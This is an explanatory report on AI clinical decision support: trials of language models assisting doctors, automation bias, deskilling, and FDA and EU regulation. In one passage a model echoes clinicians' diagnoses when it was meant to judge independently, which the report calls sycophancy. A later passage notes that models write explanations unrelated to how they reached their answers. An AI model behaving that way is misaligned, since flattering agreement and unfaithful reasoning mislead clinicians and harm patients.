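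In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from a language model often did no better than on their first attempt, or did worse, and seeing the model's written reasoning didn't help. They also tended to rate these answers poorly, perhaps because they sensed a problem but had no better diagnosis to offer. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so the size of the effect is unknown.

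Another possible remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. One group saw all of the model's predictions. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The table covers only the decisions where the model was wrong or where the software would have withheld its prediction.

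| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated among those who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated among those who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Every clinician in that group had first confirmed that a deferral did not show whether the model had predicted the condition, but some may still have read it as "no disease". The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one.

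The rise in undertreatment was about 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and 2 points among those who had, although the experienced group also contained more physicians. A real tool would probably do worse than the one in this experiment, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose what to hide. The result is a warning for any tool that sometimes gives no answer, since a GP may take the lack of an answer as reassurance.

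### Doctors with a language model

The early trials of language models tested whether doctors reason better when they have one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 US physicians in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses the physician proposed, the evidence given for and against each one, and the next steps.

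The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

The gap could have causes other than the doctors making the model's answers worse. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own without training. The scoring also favored complete lists of evidence, which a language model produces easily but a doctor with an hour for six cases may not write out. The model's score is based on three runs of the same six cases. Its estimated lead over the doctors without AI was 16 points, but the true lead could have been anywhere from 2 to 30.

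Results improved in later trials. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on a trial in which physicians with a language model did better at several patient-care tasks but spent more time on each case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the cases and scoring scheme of Goh and colleagues. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the clinician's, list any disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with the system when they answered first, and 85% when the model answered first.

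The 75% came from the clinicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from a second look at the case. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group using it.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from the same year that combine such studies. On average, clinicians with a language model did better than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. However, the effect varies a lot between models and types of case, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

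### Planted mistakes

Clinicians can do better on average with a tool and still do much worse in the cases where it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, either by following wrong ones or by missing what they leave out. Researchers need enough wrong suggestions to measure this bias, so they usually add them deliberately.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers gave only correct suggestions for the first ten mammograms. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

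| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the experts got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study did not use a real AI product, and mistakes could not hurt a patient, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they would be at work.

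Physicians trained to use AI can also be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions were error-free.

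A warning at the right moment may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average rating three other language models had given the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians.

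That is a useful gain from a simple addition. But the errors were planted, so ChatGPT might not have made them on its own, and other models may detect them easily. If all four models made the same mistake, the light would be green. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

A clinician who agrees with a wrong suggestion may be showing automation bias, or might have made the same mistake unaided. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but showed them to the doctor in only some.

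When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of doctors who could see its suggestion made the same error, compared with 38.8% of those who couldn't. The best estimate of the assistant's harmful influence is the difference, 17 percentage points, though there were so few cases that this could be chance.

Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

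These experiments contain far more errors than a good tool would make, so their overall scores are a poor guide to its average effect in a clinic. They do show how much damage each error can do, but they may underestimate it for a very accurate tool, because a clinician who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to check the next one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more when a suggestion is harder to verify. Ruth's GP can check a weight in seconds but has no quick way to check a score based on thousands of combinations of codes.

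### Who answers first

If seeing a suggestion sways clinicians towards it, one solution is to ask for their opinion first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, that varied the order. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in words.

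Physicians' accuracy did not drop even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students were more easily misled. But physicians also deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if the answer came with an explanation.

Explanations raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If these are percentage points, the AI improves average accuracy as long as it is wrong in fewer than 38% of cases (13/(13 + 21)). Most tools would be wrong less often than that. But this calculation assumes all mistakes are equally harmful, and missing one melanoma can do more harm than correctly identifying many rashes does good.

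Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly, and their result seems to favour the opposite design. Total scores were similar, but clinicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. They were also slightly faster (631 seconds a case, compared with 688), although that difference could be due to chance.

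The two studies are compatible. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their model was better than the average clinician on these cases, so deferring to it usually helped. A clinician who sees the model's answer first is likely to do well when the model is right and badly when it is wrong.

The order also affected the model. When clinicians went first, the model received their diagnoses along with the case, but was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. Much of that agreement probably came from the model copying the clinician's diagnoses, an example of the sycophancy described earlier.

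Software can avoid this by running the model before giving it the clinician's opinion, and hiding the model's answer until the clinician has entered theirs. Everett and colleagues didn't test such a version. Having clinicians go first still had some value in the flawed version they tested. After the clinicians saw the model's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

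### Trials with real patients

A trial of a clinical tool can show whether clinicians act on its suggestions, whether they find more cases, and whether patients end up better off. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on the next.

The largest trials of a language model in ordinary clinics took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. An assistant called AI Consult reads what they enter in the record and shows a green, yellow or red light. Red means the clinical officer should review the decision.

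*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Several of the researchers work for Penda, and UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* names OpenAI as the funder. The main weakness is that the reviewers judged the written record, and an assistant that comments on the record may improve the notes more than the care.

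Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues therefore tested whether patients did better (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They gave the assistant to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed.

The failure rate was 2.2% in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without, while another had 90 and 585. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could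 be zero.

Reviewers were considerably more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate when clinicians had the assistant. But there was no clear difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in diagnoses of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Clinicians with the assistant classified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). In both groups, only about one in 20 of those at risk had a diabetes test, so a better warning would have achieved little without more testing.

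The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red lights. It considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In the panel's view, the clinicians' response was justified only 28% of the time. Ignoring good advice was therefore probably a bigger problem at Penda than following bad advice. The panel judged from records, though, and may not have known that a patient couldn't afford a drug or had already tried it.

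The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions in its headline, but the trial's main measure was treatment failure, which did not change significantly. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the assistant, so there was little room for improvement. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit in such a setting. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55, and most had infections, so the trial provides very little evidence about patients like Ruth.

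### Trials of flags based on medical records

A risk score that searches the record for one condition flags patients who came in about something else, and someone has to interrupt the visit to deal with the flag.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing doctors a model's suicide-risk flag in three neurology clinics in Tennessee. At some flagged visits, a notice interrupted the doctor's work. At others, the same information appeared in the patient's record without interrupting. Doctors decided to assess the patient's suicide risk at 42% of visits with the interrupting notice and 4% of flagged visits without it. The model was the same, so the difference came from how the software displayed its result.

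For atrial fibrillation, Chalati and colleagues found only one randomised trial among their 16 studies. In this trial, PULsE-AI, Hill and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to find high-risk patients in English GP records. Practices invited one group of these patients for heart tests and gave the other routine care. In the invited group, 5.6% received a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm problem, compared with 4.9% under routine care, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the invited patients never came for the tests. Among those who did, 9.4% received a diagnosis, but these patients had chosen to be tested and may have had symptoms.

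Boustani and colleagues (2025) had more success in Indianapolis. In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, a record-based score combined with a short questionnaire led to roughly 30% more new dementia diagnoses within a year than usual care. The questionnaire may account for much of the increase. An earlier diagnosis helps the patient only if it leads to something useful, such as support at home or time to plan.

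Sepsis is one of the few conditions where researchers have linked a flag to survival. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied an early warning system called TREWS at five US hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate was about three percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the flag within three hours. The study was not a randomised trial, and clinicians may respond faster to patients who are on well-staffed wards or whose illness is easy to recognise. Those patients might survive more often anyway.

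| Tool | Did clinicians act? | Did they find more cases? | Were patients better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues | Followed 77% of reviewed red-light advice at least partly | No clear increase | No significant difference |
| Suicide-risk flag, Walsh and colleagues | 42% with an interruption, 4% without | Too few patients to tell | Too few patients to tell |
| Atrial fibrillation score, Hill and colleagues | Practices sent invitations, but most patients didn't come | No significant difference | Not established |
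| Dementia score and questionnaire, Boustani and colleagues | More assessments | Yes, roughly 30% more | Not established |
| Sepsis flag, Adams and colleagues | Some confirmed it within three hours | Not established | Lower death rate after a fast response, but not randomised |

The last column contains no convincing success. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tools in use and also found limited and inconsistent benefits for clinicians, patients and health systems. Most of the studies it covered had no organised way to look for harms caused by the AI and relied on people to report side effects and technical faults.

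### Recognising misuse in a clinic's own data

A hospital doesn't have planted errors to count, so it needs other ways to find out whether its clinicians rely on a tool too much or too little.

| Problem | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong suggestions | How often clinicians make the tool's error when they can and can't see its suggestion | Some clinicians would have made the same error anyway |
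| Missing what the tool didn't mention | Missed cases among patients without a flag, before and after launch | Nobody may ever find these cases |
| Ignoring flags | How often clinicians act on correct flags and on false ones | Dismissing a false flag is the right response |
| Losing skill | How clinicians perform without the tool, before and after months of using it | Patients and workload may have changed too |

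*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in a real clinic. Patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who could read its report. The researchers trained software to tell these specialists' notes from notes by specialists who had no report, but it did little better than guessing. They took this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments. The result does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the test could miss a specialist who followed one dangerous suggestion in 50, because that would barely change the overall pattern of the notes.

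A hospital can't tell from the share of flags dismissed whether clinicians are using a tool well. If only 7.4% of flags are correct, as with Ruth's model at the lower threshold, a GP who dismisses 90% of them may be using the tool well, or may be dismissing them without opening the record. Dinc and Ardic recommend that hospitals monitor how many alerts a system produces and how often clinicians override them. To learn whether the overrides are reasonable, a hospital also needs a review of individual decisions, like the one by the panel in Kenya.

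Alert fatigue occurs when staff get so many alerts that they stop paying attention. If it sets in, staff should respond to correct flags less often over time. The interrupting notices in the suicide-risk trial worked when only a small minority of visits produced one, but alert fatigue means that their success may not last. If ten different models each interrupted Ruth's GP several times a day, the GP would probably learn to close the notices unread.

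The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that highlights such growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

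A fall of six percentage points among experienced doctors is worrying, because some of the missed growths would become cancers. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Watching a screen for small growths is also very different from interpreting a medical history. A GP who relied on flags might gradually stop comparing old and new weights, but this study can't show whether that happens.

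None of the one-hour experiments can detect such a loss either. A practice could test for it by having its GPs assess a few old records each year without the software and comparing their answers over time. Trainees need separate attention because someone who has always had the software may never acquire the skill, so there would be no decline to measure.

### How to divide the work

Having clinicians answer before they see the tool's suggestions protects the one opinion that doesn't depend on the tool. The study by Xu and colleagues is the best evidence for this. The usual objection is that answering first takes longer and busy clinicians skip it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 clinicians assigned to answer first did not fully follow the procedure, even with researchers watching.

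A flag like Ruth's appears before the GP has formed an opinion, so one compromise would be to show the facts before the score. The software could display "8 kg lighter than in month 1, new diabetes in month 10", ask for the GP's assessment, and then reveal the score. The GP would still have to recognize the possibility of cancer without being told, but would have two lines to read instead of a whole record.

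The 8.9-point advantage for diagnosis and next steps is an argument for letting the tool answer first. This order makes most sense when the tool is clearly more accurate than its users and they can easily check its answers. The trial didn't plant any mistakes in the tool's answers to test whether clinicians would catch them, and the mammogram experiment suggests that they would miss them.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports another approach, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they are unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed this based on the radiology experiment in which AI predictions failed to improve doctors' average performance. In that experiment, the predictions helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, but worsened performance when the AI was uncertain.

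The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening provides stronger evidence for splitting the work between AI and clinicians, though it used X-rays instead of medical histories. For about half of the more than 100,000 women in the trial, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that this approach detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers for everyone, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

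Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the AI determined how much attention each woman got but didn't make the diagnosis. The strongest argument against splitting cases between the tool and clinicians comes from Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on withheld predictions, which showed that clinicians who know a tool has passed a case to them behave differently than they would without the tool, and may leave more of the ill patients untreated. Splitting also requires a tool that can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and it would not flag a wrong prediction made with high confidence.

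The most radical proposal is to let the tool work alone on some tasks. Its supporters can cite the 92% that GPT-4 scored without a doctor in the trial by Goh and colleagues, and newer models are considerably stronger. They argue that a clinician's review makes patients worse off if it adds errors. But in that trial, a doctor had already examined the patients and written up the cases, and no patient's health depended on the answers. In Kenya, where the advice concerned real patients, about one in 24 pieces of red-light advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Dinc and Ardic suggest a narrower role, in which software gathers information and prepares the work while clinicians remain responsible for decisions and treatment. Their article is a viewpoint and reports no trial of this arrangement.

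Nobody reviews the patients a risk model doesn't flag, so in that respect the model already works alone. At the higher threshold in the earlier example, these patients include 25 of the 50 who are ill. A practice could have a clinician read a small random sample of unflagged records each month. But with 25 ill patients among nearly 9,900, a sample of 100 would usually contain none, so the practice would also need to look up the earlier score of every patient who is later diagnosed.

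## The legal line between supporting a decision and making it

A developer who wants to sell a cancer model to Ruth's practice needs to know whether a regulator has to review it first. In the United States, that depends largely on whether the software supports a clinician's decision or makes it. The European Union treats much more of this software as a medical device and requires that people be able to oversee it.

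### Four conditions in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that helps diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device. If a tool meets all four of the law's conditions, its developer can sell it without FDA review.

The agency's current interpretation of the law is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it published on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The only listed change was a minor correction, which deleted a leftover reference to urgency. The guidance doesn't bind anyone, including the FDA, but the four conditions are law. In plain words, the software must:

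- leave raw measurements alone, which rules out analysing medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or streams of readings from a sensor such as a heart monitor;
- work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines;
- offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement;
- let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

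A tool that fails any one of these criteria is a device. Software that advises patients always fails, because the law excludes only tools for professionals. The health secretary can bring an excluded tool back under FDA regulation if it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

The limit on raw measurements is not entirely clear. The FDA calls repeated readings of a signal a "pattern", and software that analyses a pattern is a device. Ruth's weights in months 1 and 14 are separate measurements from ordinary visits, so a model can compare them. Hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen are a pattern, even if the software gets them from the health record.

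The FDA acknowledges a continuum between those two cases. In its examples, a tool that estimates the size of a heart attack from several troponin results over 24 hours analyses a pattern, but one that suggests fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests does not. A developer whose model uses blood results from every eight hours would be wise to ask the agency whether it counts as analysing a pattern.

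### Similar tools on opposite sides

The guidance treats some pairs of tools differently even though they do nearly the same job. FDA staff explained most of the differences at a public meeting on 11 March, and the transcript is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

| Task | Version the FDA leaves alone | Version the FDA oversees | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
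| Cardiovascular risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Too little time to review the basis |
| Diagnosis | Gives a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Gives a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms | Analyses raw measurements and directs the clinician's judgement |
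| Back pain | Recommends surgery referral or simpler care for chronic pain | Recommends care for acute pain after an injury | Too little time to review the basis |
| Radiology report | Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself | Analyses raw measurements |

The guidance ends with 32 examples of software that still counts as a device. Many analyse scans or sensor readings, but several use only information from the medical record. One detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician, much as the sepsis models described earlier do. Another uses ECG reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. A third predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure.

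Ruth's model is much more like the long-term cardiovascular score than like these. It uses diagnosis codes, prescriptions and occasional measurements, and its prediction covers a year.

The FDA also lists summaries of patient data among its examples of software that is not a device, as long as the clinician can review their basis. Its specific examples are modest, such as software that helps assemble discharge papers. But the summary that said Ruth had lost weight "since receiving advice" would have steered her GP away from cancer without recommending anything. If one product both summarises records and analyses scans, the FDA oversees only the functions that count as a device, so the summary could go unreviewed even in a product the agency has examined.

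### When the software gives only one answer

Under the FDA's interpretation, software supports a clinician's judgement by offering options, such as a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, and it may rank them. A tool that gives one specific diagnosis, treatment or score fails the condition on recommendations. Most risk models would fail it, because they give a single score.

In January 2026, the FDA announced that it does not intend to enforce its device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other three conditions. Under this policy, known as enforcement discretion, the tool still fails the legal test and is still a device. The FDA could reverse the policy with new guidance, without any change in the law, so a company that builds a product relying on it is taking a risk.

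FDA staff said at the March meeting that software that outputs a single risk score falls under the exception if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. If Ruth lived in the United States, her 6% risk score could therefore reach her doctor without the FDA having examined the model.

The FDA allows a tool to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable." Without this exception, developers could avoid regulation by adding diagnoses that nobody believed in, which would make the tool worse. But it is hard to decide when only one answer is appropriate, and the FDA doesn't set a numerical threshold.

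In month 10, a tool could reasonably have listed type 2 diabetes as Ruth's only diagnosis, since at most about 1% of people with new diabetes have pancreatic cancer. By month 14 her risk of pancreatic cancer was 6%, and a tool that still listed only type 2 diabetes would have left out the possibility her GP most needed to consider. The developer has to set a cutoff somewhere between those figures, below which the tool doesn't show a diagnosis, and the doctor may never learn that the developer made this clinical choice.

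### Why urgent tools fail

The FDA says software for critical, urgent decisions can't meet the condition on independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to study the basis for a recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure.

Before the January update, urgency counted against a tool under both the condition on recommendations and the one on independent review. It now counts only under the second. The setting alone doesn't determine whether a tool is regulated, so a risk score for intensive care patients can go unregulated if it isn't meant to drive urgent decisions. FDA staff also said that a tool predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail, though they gave no example of one that would pass.

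This rule is sensible for sepsis, where a nurse may have minutes to respond. But it depends on how quickly the illness requires a decision, not on how much time the clinician has. In the FDA's examples of acceptable tools, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence behind the recommendation. Ruth's GP has about ten minutes and a diabetes review to complete. Ruth's possible cancer isn't urgent in the FDA's sense, since a decision can wait a few days, but few GPs would use that time to read a validation study.

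Severity also has little effect on whether the rule requires review. A missed pancreatic cancer can be as deadly as missed sepsis, but a model that detects the cancer can be exempt because its errors cause harm more slowly.

### Can a clinician review a pattern?

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by explaining the tool's purpose, its inputs, and how they built and tested it. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and show which data are missing or unexpected. The agency also wants the most useful information to come first, so that the clinician isn't overwhelmed.

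One of the device examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Doctors have plenty of time to assess the studies behind it, but it still counts as a device for three reasons: it doesn't adequately disclose which facts it uses, doctors can't tell whether the developers tested it on separate and suitably varied data, and it doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

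All three are failures of disclosure, so the developer could probably fix them with better documentation. The same is true of another example, a tool that ranks depression treatments but doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it relies on. These examples suggest that a clinician needs enough information to judge how far to trust the tool, but doesn't need to be able to repeat its calculation.

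Elsewhere, the guidance sets a higher standard, saying that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see clearly how the software applied its logic to the patient. This is easy to show when a tool matches a patient to a guideline, but much harder when a sequence model has learned from combinations of thousands of codes. A list of influential factors helps, but equally good models can produce different lists.

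Language models have a similar problem because they can write a clear medical argument that has little to do with how they reached their answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed. FDA staff say a language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations, but this only restates the condition.

If the law requires doctors to be able to follow how the software reached its answer, most of the models described here would fail and need FDA review. If good documentation is enough, many would pass, but nobody would have checked the law's main assumption that doctors who can review the basis for an answer will rely on their own judgement.

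A developer could test that assumption by repeating the pneumonia experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with its own tool, to see whether the tool's explanations help clinicians notice wrong recommendations better than the heat maps did. The FDA says developers may need to test whether users can review a recommendation, but gives no specific advice on what kind of test would be good enough.

The FDA gives an example of a more promising approach, a tool that compares the daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to those of similar people in a database. It also flags days with missing data. This is close to Zheng's proposal to show doctors a group of comparable patients. Ruth's GP could question such a comparison without having to check how much weight a model gives each code.

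Even this wouldn't help with patients the tool doesn't flag. The condition covers recommendations the software presents, and when it presents none, there is no basis for the clinician to review.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for early input. The discussion paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

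The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The table uses examples from the paper that appear in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

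| What the software does | Lower harm if wrong | Higher harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

This would correct one weakness of the current test by counting severity directly. A score of 6% for Ruth would rate low on independence but high on harm, because a cancer could be missed. A notice telling her GP to order a scan would rate higher on independence, and perhaps on harm, even if the same model produced it.

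According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would make no difference. The agency would also look at whole conversations, since a chatbot can begin with general information and end by telling someone what to do. It would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital trips as harms.

The paper's second main idea is to test these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Tests can't cover everything someone might type into a chatbot, just as exams can't cover every patient a doctor will meet. Developers would first run standard tests of medical knowledge, recognition of emergencies, handling of uncertainty, and consistency when someone rewords a question. They would then check the device in more realistic conditions, such as with old patient records, a silent run, trained actors,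 clinicians' reviews of real cases, or a study with patients. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence.

The FDA would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. MAI-DxO's results support testing the whole product, because the same set of instructions improved some language models' accuracy much more than others'. For questions with no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. The second standard is rather low, since a device that barely met it would be worse than about half the clinicians it might advise.

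The comparison with doctors has limits. A doctor who passes an exam has also spent years treating patients under supervision. One doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients, but an update to a language model can introduce the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. The company that makes the medical device may not control the update, and the FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes.

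Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights another proposal, under which the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly supports this and argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. Monitoring does catch some failures of this kind, but it can also give badly wrong figures because doctors' responses to a tool change the outcomes used to judge it. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

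By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would give the same device the same position. The Chamber also worries that small differences between devices could lead to very different requirements, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries.

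The business group objects to the word "competency", because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. It also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. The FDA is concerned that patients may be less able than professionals to spot a wrong answer, which seems a good reason for at least some extra caution. Provider groups focused on responsibility for safety and performance, which they want developers to bear, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

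In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington expects formal rules to take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance came several years later. Covington also points out that the FDA's new discussion paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices. The four conditions still determine whether a language model that suggests diagnoses to doctors is a device.

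Sources disagree about whether any regulated device uses generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics cites UpDoc as an example, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 for a narrow task under clinicians' supervision. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, but a fixed protocol determines what happens, which may explain the disagreement.

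### What US developers have to disclose

Clinicians need information about a tool before they can review it. ONC, the US federal office that certifies health record systems, addressed this in a separate regulation called HTI-1. From January 2025, it required vendors of certified systems to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its purpose, uses to avoid, inputs, training data, fairness checks and results from outside tests.

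The rule applied whether or not the tool was a device, so it could cover a risk score that the FDA had decided not to regulate. It required disclosure but did not set a minimum accuracy. A vendor could comply by reporting that nobody had tested the tool outside the hospital where it was built. That disclosure would still be useful to a buyer, who could then ask for a silent run.

In December 2025, the same office proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on vendors. Hospitals should therefore check which duties apply when they buy a tool, and use the contract to require the information they need.

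Congress may redraw the regulatory boundaries. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft, the PATIENT AI Act, that would specify which AI health products the FDA would oversee and which ONC would. The bill would apply stricter scrutiny to higher-risk tools and let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, which would suit models that developers retrain often. Senator Bill Cassidy's committee invited comments on the draft until 1 December.

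### The European approach

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis, prediction or treatment, even if a doctor can review its recommendations and makes the final decision. In a 2017 case about prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice held that a function that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses is a medical device. In the US, the FDA's guidance includes drug interaction alerts among its examples of software that isn't a medical device.

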